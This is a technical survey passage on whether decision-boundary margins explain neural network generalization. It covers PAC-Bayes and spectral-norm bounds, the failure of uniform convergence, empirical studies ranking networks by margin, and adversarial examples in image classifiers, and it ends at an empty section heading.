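Width appears explicitly only in ln(h), but it also affects the b_i. In the random m × m matrix from the previous section, with entries of variance 1/m, each neuron's incoming weights have length about 1. Then b is about m while s stays near 2, so b/s is about 50 at width 100 and 200 at width 400. Widening a network can raise the bound even when its predictions and geometric margins stay the same. For example, duplicating every hidden neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies multiplies b/s by √2 in every matrix except the last. Subtracting a fixed reference matrix, such as the initial weights, before computing b can reduce it when training moves the weights only a little.

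Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar result by adding random noise to the weights. PAC-Bayes theorems bound the error of a classifier with noisy weights, and the bound rises with the distance between the distribution of those weights and a distribution fixed before seeing the data. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, that distance is the squared length of the weight vector divided by 2σ². The noise is harmless if it changes every score by less than γ/4, so a larger margin allows a larger σ and gives a smaller bound.

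Here width enters through the noise. A random h × h matrix with entries of size σ can have a spectral norm of order σ√(h·ln h), so a wide network tolerates less noise per weight. With ‖W_i‖_F for the Frobenius norm of the i-th matrix, the middle term of the bound becomes a constant times

√( R²·D²·h·ln(Dh)·(s₁ × … × s_D)²·[(‖W₁‖_F/s₁)² + … + (‖W_D‖_F/s_D)²] / (γ²n) ).

Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledged that the revised version of the 2017 bound is always at least as good as theirs. They also found that their bound needs structure in the weight matrices, such as a few dominant directions or many similar neurons, to be tighter than a bound based on the number of weights. It can't be expected to be tighter for unstructured random matrices. This matters for the comparison with random sampling because a sampled network's weights come from a random distribution and have little structure beyond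 what fitting a few examples requires.

The product of spectral norms grows exponentially with depth whenever the norms exceed 1. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification via an All-Layer Margin*, avoided this by changing the definition of the margin. Their all-layer margin is the smallest combined change to the outputs of all the layers that alters the predicted class, with each change measured relative to the size of the layer's input. The resulting bound depends on the sizes of the hidden outputs and on how sensitive the layers are at the data, so steep regions that contain no examples don't loosen it. However, the all-layer margin can't be computed from the weights alone, and it is no longer a distance between inputs.

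### An argument from distance alone

A different argument uses the geometric margin itself and does not involve the weights. Xu and Mannor developed the general form of this argument, and *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) applied it to the distance between training examples and a network's decision boundary.

Suppose that every training example has a geometric margin greater than γ. Cover the region where the data lie with balls of radius γ/2, and split each ball into cells by true class. Any two inputs in the same cell are at most γ apart. If a cell contains a training example, the boundary is too far away to pass between that example and any other input in the cell, so the network labels the whole cell correctly. Errors can occur only in cells without a training example. If K cells cover all the data and K is much smaller than n, few new examples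 will land in an empty one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between training and test error is at most

√( (2K·ln 2 + 2·ln(1/δ)) / n ).

A larger margin allows larger balls, which means fewer cells. Neither the width nor the depth of the network appears, and the argument would work just as well for a classifier that isn't a network. But the number of balls is exponential in the dimension of the data. For data on a smooth k-dimensional surface it is at most (2c/γ)^k, where c depends on the shape of the surface. With c = 1, two classes and 10,000 examples, the part of the bound that depends on K is as follows:

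| Dimension k | Balls at γ = 0.5 | Bound at γ = 0.5 | Bound at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 17 | 0.53 |

Doubling the margin divides the bound by 2^(k/2), so it helps most in high dimensions, where the bound is least useful. In ten dimensions with γ = 0.5, reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 290 million examples. Photographs surely have more than ten degrees of freedom, though far fewer than they have pixels.

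The problem is worse at the margins found in practice. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Paiton and colleagues, almost every image had a decision boundary within a distance of 0.25. Two images whose 3,072 pixel values each differ by 0.1 are 5.5 apart, so a ball of radius 0.125 around a typical image would rarely contain another image. At these distances, the argument can't explain the network's 95% accuracy.

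The linear theorem avoids the exponential because a flat boundary can't bend around individual examples. The network bounds avoid it by limiting the weights, but the margin they use can shrink even when the geometric margin doesn't.

### Bounds above 1

Most of the network bounds are above 1, so they place no useful limit on an error rate, which can't exceed 1 anyway. Lecture slides from the University of Washington note that the bounds are rarely below 1 when real values are plugged in. An example with the 2017 formula shows how hard this is to avoid. With inputs of length 1, 50,000 training examples and three random 1,000 × 1,000 matrices with spectral norm 2, the product of the norms is 8 and the bracket in C is about 2,600. The network's output has length at most 8, so no output margin can exceed 8√2, or about 11.3. Even at that margin, the middle term is about 8 before the logarithm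 and the constant are included. Bringing it below 1 would take more than 3 million examples.

A bound that is far too large can still rank networks correctly, in which case it would identify what makes one network better than another. Experiments on trained networks can test whether a bound ranks them correctly. One can also compute a tighter bound numerically for a particular network. Dziugaite and Roy did this in 2017 with the PAC-Bayes method and got values below 1, but for a network with random noise in its weights, so their guarantee doesn't cover the original network.

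A bound that ranks networks correctly should at least fall when there is more training data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the 2017 bounds can rise instead. They trained a five-layer ReLU network of width 1,024 on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, with a batch size of 1, until 99% of the training examples had an output margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43). The product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to n, so the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data would reduce the test error to under a third and make the bounds more than six times as large. The bounds did better with larger batches, so how badly they fail depends on how the network is trained.

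### Where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter attributed the problem to uniform convergence, the method used to derive most of these bounds. They proved that it can fail even for a linear classifier trained by gradient descent.

Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label y, and d Gaussian noise coordinates. The signal is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and the noise vector has a squared length of about 32. Starting from zero, one gradient step of size 1 sets the weights to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. On a new example, the signal then contributes 4 to the output margin. The new example's noise is independent of the training noise, and when d = 1,024n it contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The model misclassifies the example only if this amount is −4 or less, which happens about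 once in 30,000 examples.

On a training example, the noise matters because the weights contain that same noise vector. The noise contributes about 32 and the signal 4, for an output margin of 36. If we reverse the noise of every training example and keep the signal and the label, the noise contributes −32, the margin falls to −28, and the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction δ of unlucky datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for all classifiers. If δ is at most a quarter, then for at least half of all datasets, neither the dataset nor its reversed version is excluded. The bound must therefore cover a classifier trained on one dataset and evaluated on the reversed version, where its measured error is 100% and its true error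 is almost zero. Such a bound can't be much below 1, even if it covers only the classifiers that training actually produces, all of which have a tiny test error.

The linear margin theorem also gives no useful bound here. The weight vector has length 6√n, so the geometric margin γ of the training examples is 36/(6√n) = 6/√n, and R is about 5.7. The term 2R/(γ√n) is therefore about 1.9, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1, although the classifier errs on only one example in 30,000.

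To show that trained networks can behave similarly, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved each training point straight across the gap to the other sphere, where the correct label is the opposite one. The network misclassified all the moved points, giving each one the label of its original training point. The boundary was therefore too far from the training data in that direction, although random new points rarely landed in the regions where the network was wrong.

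Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem is about a method of proof, so a large margin could still be what makes a network accurate even if uniform convergence can't establish it. They note that the theorem covers two-sided bounds on the gap between training and test error, and wouldn't apply to a bound that limited only how far test error exceeds training error. However, they knew of no tool for proving such a bound, and they showed that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem. The theorem also doesn't rule out that uniform convergence works when training includes an explicit penalty such as weight decay.

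Uniform convergence can fail for one algorithm on one distribution even though, in classical theory, a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that these claims are consistent because learnability requires success on every possible distribution.

### Bounds from 2025 that avoid width

Nagarajan and Kolter suggested algorithmic stability as an alternative, and researchers have since used it to prove a margin bound that doesn't grow with width. Stability measures how much the trained network changes when one training example is replaced, so the proof doesn't have to cover all classifiers at once. If the loss on an example is nearly the same whether or not it was in the training set, the training loss is a good guide to the loss on new data.

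Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, applied this to deep networks with smooth activations. They showed that the expected gap between test and training loss is at most about 2.2/n times the sum of the training losses over all the steps of gradient descent. When the data have a margin γ, the loss falls quickly and the sum stays small. The resulting bound on test error is of order e^(O(D))/(γ²n), where e^(O(D)) is a factor exponential in the depth D. The comparable earlier bound was of order e^(O(D))·√(h/n)/γ² for width h, so quadrupling the width doubles it but leaves the new bound unchanged.

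The width only has to exceed a power of ln(n)/γ. Here γ is a margin in the feature space of the kernel regime, not a distance between images. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, and it doesn't predict that accuracy improves with width unless γ also increases with width.

Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers under the Hard Margin Condition*, defined the margin as a property of the data instead of the classifier. Let η(x) be the average label, between −1 and 1, of examples with input x. Their hard-margin condition requires η to stay at least some fixed distance from 0, so that at every input one label is clearly more likely than the other. If |η| is always at least 0.4, a network whose estimate of η is off by less than 0.4 everywhere predicts the likelier label at every input. Avoidable errors therefore disappear much faster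 than the estimate improves.

Under this condition and a smoothness assumption on η, they proved that the excess over the lowest possible error can shrink like n^(−α), where α can be arbitrarily large if η is smooth enough. At α = 3, doubling the data divides the bound on the excess by 8. The condition is about label noise, but when η changes at a limited rate, it also keeps inputs with different likelier labels apart. If |η| is at least 0.4 and η changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, these inputs are at least 0.4 apart.

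The theorem concerns networks that exactly minimise a squared loss plus a weight penalty, and gradient descent may not find such networks. It supports the idea that well-separated classes are easy to learn. The third link requires a comparison between two networks that fit the same data with different margins, which the theorem does not provide.

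## How well margins predict test accuracy across trained networks

Theory does not settle how margin relates to test accuracy, so researchers have trained collections of networks and compared the two. The weakest claim such a comparison can support is that, across a varied collection, networks with larger margins tend to be more accurate. A stronger claim is that margins correctly rank two networks that differ in only one training choice, such as width. Neither claim establishes that larger margins cause higher accuracy, because the training choice could raise both separately. Testing for a cause requires changing the margin and seeing whether accuracy changes with it.

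### Margins across hundreds of networks

The best-known positive result comes from *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018), in which researchers at Google trained 216 nine-layer convolutional networks and 216 residual networks on CIFAR-10, and 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Each group of networks included three widths and several strengths of weight decay. Some of the convolutional networks also used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and some were trained on data with 20% of the labels wrong.

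For each network, the researchers computed first-order estimates of the distance to the decision boundary in the input space and at three hidden layers, and divided them by the spread of the layer's outputs. They summarised the distances at each layer with five numbers: the median, the two quartiles and the two limits beyond which a value counts as an outlier. They used a linear formula to predict the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy, from the logarithms of these 20 numbers. They fitted the formula to nine tenths of the networks and tested it on the rest.

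The table shows how much of the variation in the gap each formula explained in the networks held back for testing. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means the formula did worse than predicting the average gap for every network.

| Numbers used in the formula | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances at the input and three hidden layers | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
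| The same, not divided by the spread | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Distances at the best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Output margin, normalised as in the 2017 bound of Bartlett and colleagues | 0.70 | not tested | not tested |
| Input margin, estimated from gradients as by Sokolić and colleagues | negative | negative | negative |

Distances in the hidden layers predicted the gap well, but an estimate of the input margin, the quantity closest to the geometric margin, did not predict it well in any of the three collections. The researchers also compared two networks, one trained on partly wrong labels that reached 55.2% test accuracy and another that reached 85.1%. The more accurate network had larger margins in its hidden layers but slightly smaller ones at the input.

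The formula's coefficients came from networks of the same family as those it predicted, so the high scores don't show that one formula works for all networks. The collections also included networks with such heavy weight decay that they fitted the training data badly. A network with 61% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy has a gap of only 1 percentage point, but it is a worse classifier than one with 100% and 90%.

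Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution of Classification Margins*, found a similar correlation in a much narrower set of networks. They trained 100 convolutional networks to tell cars from birds in CIFAR-10 and varied only the scale of the random starting weights. They divided each output margin by the product of the layers' norms, sorted these normalised margins for all 10,000 training images and measured the area under the resulting curve, which is large when most images have large normalised margins. When they put the networks into groups of ten, the groups with larger areas had lower test error. Larger starting weights went with smaller margins and more errors, so the starting weights could have affected accuracy other than through the margins.

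In another experiment, the researchers trained a network until it fitted all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then gradually dropped the images with the largest margins from the training set. A well-performing network kept its test accuracy even when only 200 images remained. This resembles a support vector machine, in which only the points nearest the boundary matter, except that the important images differed between training runs. The result is evidence that images with small margins are enough to maintain accuracy late in training, but it doesn't show whether two networks with different margins will differ in accuracy.

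### Changing one training choice at a time

A poor predictor can look good when the networks being compared vary widely. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a measure that captures a network's depth perfectly and is otherwise random. Depth had a large effect on the generalization gap in the paper's networks, so this measure would correlate fairly well with the gap across the whole collection but would be useless for comparing networks of equal depth.

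"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" varied the width, depth, batch size, dropout, learning rate, weight decay and optimiser of convolutional networks. Training every combination of three options for each gave 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, and repetitions and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, because differences in the final loss would otherwise have predicted which networks generalised better. Fewer than 5% of the networks failed to reach that loss.

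They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that the measure ranked correctly minus the share it ranked wrongly. The score is 1 when every pair is right, 0 for guessing and −1 when every pair is wrong. They computed it for all pairs and again for networks that differed in a single choice. In the table, a positive score means that the network with the larger margin, the smaller norm or the fewer weights usually had the smaller gap. The path norm adds up the squared products of the weights along every route from input to output. Sharpness is high when a small relative change in the weights can cause many training errors.

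| Measure | All pairs | Only width differs | Only depth differs | Only dropout differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output margin | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.76 | −0.59 |
| Output margin ÷ spectral product | −0.57 | −0.18 | −0.91 | −0.78 |
| Output margin ÷ Frobenius product | −0.30 | −0.09 | −0.91 | −0.29 |
| Output margin ÷ path norm | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Spectral product alone | −0.56 | −0.22 | −0.91 | −0.72 |
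| Frobenius product alone | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.91 | −0.20 |
| Path norm alone | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.93 | −0.19 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Sharpness | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

(An appendix to the paper prints the scores of the output margin with the opposite signs, but the text and the results on the second dataset agree with the signs given here.)

The output margin alone ranked 56% of all pairs correctly, hardly better than guessing. This is partly because the stopping rule ended training at the same average loss for every network. If every training example had a two-class loss of exactly 0.01, every output margin would be 4.6. The networks can therefore differ only in how their margins are spread around a similar level. Jiang and colleagues used the margin that 10% of the training examples fall below, which captures some of that spread.

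Normalising the margin usually made its predictions worse. When only width varied, the output margin ranked 56% of the pairs correctly, but this fell to 41% after division by the spectral product. Wider networks usually generalised better but had larger norm products, as expected, since these products grow with width in random networks. Depth had an even stronger effect because each extra layer adds another factor to the product. Dividing by the path norm avoided these reversals, but the path norm predicted just as well without the margin, and adding the margin to any of the norms improved predictions very little.

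More dropout usually reduced the generalization gap, but it also reduced the output margin, so the network with the larger margin had the larger gap in about 80% of the pairs that differed in dropout.

A rule that ignores margins and always picks the wider network scored 0.17, better than the output margin and about as well as the path norm. Even a simulated forecaster given each network's true gap, with a random error of about two percentage points, scored only 0.36 when width alone varied, so the differences between widths must have been small. On the second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), picking the wider network was right in only 52% of pairs.

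Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging the scores in this way, since a good average can hide complete failures. They trained their own networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and tested 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues. For each pair of settings that differed in one choice, they trained ten networks per setting, compared all 100 pairs of networks across the two settings, and recorded how often a measure ranked the two networks in the wrong order. They judged each measure by its worst result instead of its average.

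None of the 24 measures passed, because each was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings. This test is the right standard for a theory that margins, or anything else, fully explain generalisation. It is too strict for the weaker claim that margins are one influence among several, because another influence could outweigh them in some settings.

Dziugaite and colleagues' result for width is more worrying because it concerns the data rather than the measures. Of 4,000 pairs of settings that differed only in width, just 328 had a difference in test error that could be distinguished from random variation between training runs. They suggest that the networks were all so overparameterised that widening them further made little difference. Since a measure can't predict a difference that doesn't exist, testing whether margins explain the benefit of width requires networks narrow enough,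 or training sets small enough, for width to matter.

### Margins in the directions in which the data vary

The NeurIPS conference hosted a competition in 2020 to find better predictors of generalisation, which Mouton, Theunissen and Davel describe in *Input margins can predict generalization too*. The organisers supplied 550 trained networks in eight groups, on six image datasets. Entrants saw the networks and their training data in four of the groups, and had to write a program to rank the networks in the four hidden groups by generalisation gap. All the networks had a training loss close to zero, so ranking them by gap was nearly the same as ranking them by test accuracy.

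The organisers scored entries by conditional mutual information, which is how much information a measure gives about which of two networks has the larger gap when some of their training choices are already known. A measure that only detects width, for example, gets no credit when the widths are known.

The winning entry measured how tightly the training images of each class cluster in the hidden layers and how far apart the clusters are. It combined this with the network's accuracy on blends of two training images. The clustering measure is related to margins, because tight clusters that are far apart leave room for a wide margin between them. The winning team also improved the hidden-layer margins of the 2018 study by measuring them on blended or altered images, but this was not their best method. The runners-up measured how well networks performed on altered copies of their training images.

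In 2023, Mouton and colleagues measured input-space margins in the same networks. They averaged the margin over 5,000 training images and computed Kendall's correlation between this average and test accuracy. Ordinary input margins did not predict test accuracy in most of the groups. A rough first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary predicted accuracy better than DeepFool, which repeats the step to land closer to the boundary. If the geometric margin were what mattered, the more careful estimate should have done better.

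One proposed explanation is that the nearest point of the decision boundary usually lies in a direction in which real images never vary. In MNIST, for example, the pixels along the border are black in every training image. A network may change its answer if someone brightens those pixels slightly, which gives it a small geometric margin, but no new digit will have bright border pixels, so that boundary point doesn't affect test accuracy.

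They therefore measured the distance only along directions in which the training images do vary. To find these, they first used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the images differ most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they differ most, and so on. They kept the first 3 to 8 directions, stopping where further ones explained little more of the variation. An MNIST image, by comparison, has 784 pixels.

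The first-order distance needs just one change. The score difference between the correct class i and another class j stays the same, but the gradient keeps only its components along the chosen directions:

d(x) = (f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖P(∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x))‖,

where P is the matrix whose rows are those directions. The program computes this for every other class, picks the class with the smallest distance and moves a quarter of the way towards it within the chosen directions. It resets any pixel that has left the range found in the data, and then repeats the calculation from the new point until the distance stops changing.

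Measuring distance only along directions in which the data vary can reverse a ranking of networks. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, the data vary only along the first, and two networks both have a score difference of 6 at some image. The gradient of the score difference is (3, 40) for network A and (6, 8) for network B. The ordinary first-order distances are 6/40.1, or 0.15, for A and 6/10 = 0.6 for B, so B seems safer. Along the first coordinate, the distances are 6/3 = 2 for A and 6/6 = 1 for B. New images differ from old ones only in that coordinate, so A is safer.

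In the experiments, these constrained margins predicted test accuracy better than ordinary input margins and generally better than hidden-layer margins. Mouton and colleagues chose how to select the directions without looking at the four groups that the competition had kept hidden, which makes it less likely that they tuned the method to fit the results. The calculation took one or two minutes per network.

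The later experiments in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) support the explanation. In two groups of networks where the restriction had helped most, margins along the first ten principal components were highly predictive, while margins along later components were much less so. Adding more and more of the later components to the first ones eventually made the predictions no better than those from ordinary input margins.

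These results support a different version of the third link from the one in the mango example. Test accuracy correlates with the boundary's distance from the data in the few directions in which the data vary most, and only weakly with the shortest distance across all directions. The two versions coincide in the mango example because the mangoes vary in both colour and softness.

### Setting the margin directly

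None of this establishes that wide margins cause high accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine to show why. Its weight vector is shorter when the margin is wider, and some valid bounds on its test error grow with the vector's length. But doubling the vector after training makes these bounds worse without changing the test error, so the length is a good predictor only if it isn't altered after training.

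Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, did interfere. They normalised the output margin of an example x as

m(x) × (√d₁/‖W₁‖_F) × … × (√d_L/‖W_L‖_F) × (√d₀/‖x‖),

where d₀ is the number of input values and d_l is the number of neurons in layer l. The square roots compensate for the growth of the Frobenius norm with width.

Their method fixes every part of this formula. They first rescale each input to length √d₀, which is 28 for an MNIST image. They replace cross-entropy with a squared loss that is zero only when every example has an output margin of exactly a chosen value α. After every training step, they rescale each weight matrix to a Frobenius norm of √d_l. All the factors then equal 1, so a network that reaches zero loss has a normalised margin of α on every training example.

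Farhang and colleagues first used the method to challenge evidence for the 2017 bound. Bartlett and colleagues had found that networks trained on random labels have smaller spectrally normalised margins than networks trained on true labels. Farhang and colleagues reproduced this with 1,000 MNIST images. The network trained on true labels had 81% test accuracy and mostly larger margins than the one trained on random labels, which had 8.3% test accuracy. They then trained again with the weights constrained, using a target of α = 100 for the random labels and α = 1 for the true ones. The network trained on random labels now had the larger normalised margins, but its test accuracy was 10%, compared with 81% for the other network. The bound still holds in this case, but it ranks the two networks in the wrong order.

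In a second experiment, they trained pairs of networks on the same 500 MNIST images with the same target margin. One network in each pair also had to fit 1,000 images with random labels at that margin. The two networks' distributions of normalised margins overlapped, but their test accuracies were very different.

In the third experiment, Farhang and colleagues compared gradient descent with random sampling. They drew random weights until a network fitted five MNIST images, then used gradient descent to train a second network with almost the same normalised margins. They made 1,000 such pairs at each of several widths. The sampled and trained networks differed in average test accuracy, so the difference must come from some property other than the normalised margins. This could still be the geometric margin, since two networks with equal normalised margins can have boundaries at different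 distances from the data.

The normalised margin explains differences in test accuracy between networks trained in the ordinary way, but not why networks that fit random labels fail, or why gradient descent and random sampling give different accuracies at the same margin. When Farhang and colleagues trained on true labels without added obstacles and changed only the target margin, test accuracy followed the margin closely. They also averaged the predictions of many networks with small normalised margins and found that the average made fewer errors. Averaging cancels random variation between networks, so that variation seems to cause at least some of the extra errors at small margins.

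Attempts to enlarge margins through training have had mixed results. According to the 2018 Google study, Sokolić and colleagues improved accuracy by training for a larger estimated input margin. Elsayed and colleagues used a loss that rewards large margins at the input and in the hidden layers, but Mouton and colleagues report that this measurably increased the margins without significantly improving test accuracy. Jiang and colleagues point out that such a failure is hard to interpret. The added term may make the loss harder to minimise, or gradient descent may already enlarge the margin without it, in which case adding the term would change little.

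### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) measured the amount of decision boundary close to the data instead of its distance from the data. They relied on a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939, which implies that the region within a small distance ε of a smooth surface has a volume of about 2ε times the surface's area. Computing the area of a boundary in thousands of dimensions is infeasible, but one can estimate the volume by drawing random points and counting how many lie within ε of the boundary.

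Burfitt and colleagues drew 100,000 points from small cubes around training images. At each point, they changed every pixel by about 0.002 or 0.003 in the direction that increased the loss fastest, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They used the share of points where the class changed as their measure of boundary volume near the training data. This estimate can only be too low, because the altered point may miss a nearby boundary. They made a second measurement around points on the boundary, which they found on straight lines between images of different classes.

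They then trained small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 with dropout rates from 0 to 0.5, ten networks per rate. In convolutional networks, the volume near the training data was smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, accuracy peaked at rates of 0.3 to 0.4 and the volume was lowest around 0.3. The volume between the classes generally rose with dropout, so the accurate networks had less boundary near the training images and slightly more between the classes.

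Fully connected networks had no such consistent pattern. On MNIST, the volume near the training data was again lowest at about the best dropout rate. On Fashion-MNIST, it kept falling as dropout increased past the most accurate rate. On CIFAR-10, the curves were noisy and accuracy had three peaks. Burfitt and colleagues note that the best accuracy still coincided with a turning point in one of the two volumes. This is weak evidence, because either volume could turn in either direction and noisy curves have many turning points. The convolutional result is more convincing because the same volume had a minimum in nearly the same place on all three datasets, and with two different optimisers on MNIST.

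Their networks were small, with at most three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons in the fully connected case. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that many measures of generalisation are fragile, includes the larger ResNet-50, a residual network, and DenseNet-121, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. It scores how far each measure shifts when the details of training change. The number of weights scores 0 because training does not change it, and the reciprocal of the output margin scores between 0.11 and 0.25, depending on the architecture and dataset. A standard PAC-Bayes measure scores between about 0.4 and 0.8. The output margin is therefore among the steadier measures computed from trained weights, but a steady measure can still be a poor predictor, as the output margin was for Jiang and colleagues.

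ResNet-50 has over 20 million weights, but the largest models of 2026 are far larger, and none of these studies tested whether margins predict accuracy at that size. Most of those models process text. The distance between two images has no obvious equivalent for two sentences, so researchers would first have to decide what to measure.

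## High accuracy with a boundary close to the data

Image classifiers with excellent test accuracy have adversarial examples next to almost every image. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually with an optimisation program, so that a classifier gets it wrong although a person sees no difference. If a network can be right 95% of the time with its decision boundary this close to the data, then accuracy doesn't require a large geometric margin, and the third link fails in its simplest form. This older observation helps explain why ordinary input margins predicted accuracy so badly.

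### How close the boundary is

The two CIFAR-10 networks of Paiton and colleagues share the ResNet-50 architecture. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training. At each step, adversarial training searches for a small change to the image that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the altered image its original label. The table shows how the accuracy of both networks falls as the search is allowed to make larger changes.

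| Length of the change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 86.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.7% |

The typical distance to the boundary is therefore a little over 0.1 for the ordinary network and between 0.5 and 1 for the other. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, alters each number by 0.0018, less than half the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can record.

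Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a network with 94.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 0% under an attack that could change each number in an image by up to 8/255, or eight brightness steps. To find out why, they generated images by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network assigned the image to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They then estimated how many directions these images vary in, using a measure that equals 3,072 if the variation is the same in every direction and 1 if all the images lie on a line. The measure was about 3,060 for the generated images and about 10 for real photographs of a class.

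Their explanation is that each class takes up so much of the input space that any photograph is close to every other class. In a simulation that used ellipsoids in place of classes, the distance from a random point to the ellipsoid fell from about 22 to about 7 as the ellipsoid went from a few dimensions to all 3,072. That is still some 70 times the distance Paiton and colleagues found around photographs, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. But across 18 networks, classes with fewer dimensions were associated with longer distances and better resistance to attack, as predicted.

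### What adversarial training costs

In the table, the network with the larger margin has the lower accuracy on unaltered images, which is common. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same attacks on every model. It compares their accuracy on unaltered images with published results for ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and gives the gap in percentage points.

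| Dataset and permitted change | Models | Mean accuracy on unaltered images | Mean gap to ordinary network | Mean gap, exact architecture matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 per number | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, length up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8/255 per number | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, up to 4/255 per number | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

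The gap is much smaller for some of the best models. The strongest model for changes of length 0.5 on CIFAR-10 has 95.5% accuracy on unaltered images and 87.3% under attack. Its baseline is 95.3%, but that figure comes from a shallower and narrower network because nobody had published an ordinary result for the same architecture. Among the nine models in that group whose baseline has the same architecture, the closest was 0.8 points behind. The comparison may also understate the loss of accuracy, since about a quarter of the models in the first row trained on additional images. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024.

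Accuracy and robustness can improve together. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes networks trained on a mixture of unaltered images and attacks of several sizes. Raising the share of unaltered images increased a large residual network's ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.2% to 94.6%, but reduced its accuracy under attacks of 8/255 from 48.3% to 46.6%. In a smaller network, the same change raised ordinary accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% and accuracy under attack from 43.5% to 44.9%.

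Even so, adversarial training usually makes the shortest distance to the boundary several times longer and lowers test accuracy, which is the opposite of what the mango example suggests.

### Short in a few directions, long in most

The geometric margin is only the shortest distance from an image to the boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies 0.1 from an image. Moving at an angle θ to the shortest path reaches it after a distance of 0.1/cos θ. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the shortest path, with a cosine of about 1/55 in magnitude. Half of all directions lead away from the boundary and never reach it, and the other half typically reach it after a distance of about 5.5.

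A new photograph doesn't differ from the training photographs in the direction that reaches the boundary soonest, so it can be several units from all of them and still be on the right side of a boundary that passes within 0.1 of each. But the calculation applies to every flat boundary, however poorly it classifies, so a long distance to the boundary in random directions doesn't show that a classifier is good.

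For each of 100 test images, Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and continued until they had 50 directions. In the ordinary network, a change of length 0.25 in the tenth direction still altered the label for about nine images in ten. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, a linear classifier with ten classes would have at most nine such directions, because only nine flat surfaces separate one class from the others, so the network's boundary must bend.

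They also drew random mixtures of these directions and found that the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they included more directions. This is evidence that adversarial examples are not isolated points and do not lie on thin spikes of the boundary. The averages leave out many of the longer distances, because they include only mixtures that reached the boundary before any pixel left its valid range, which could be as few as 40% for the ordinary network. The boundary is thus close throughout a sizeable region, but the search covered only 50 of 3,072 dimensions, chosen because the boundary was close along them.

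### What the short directions have in common

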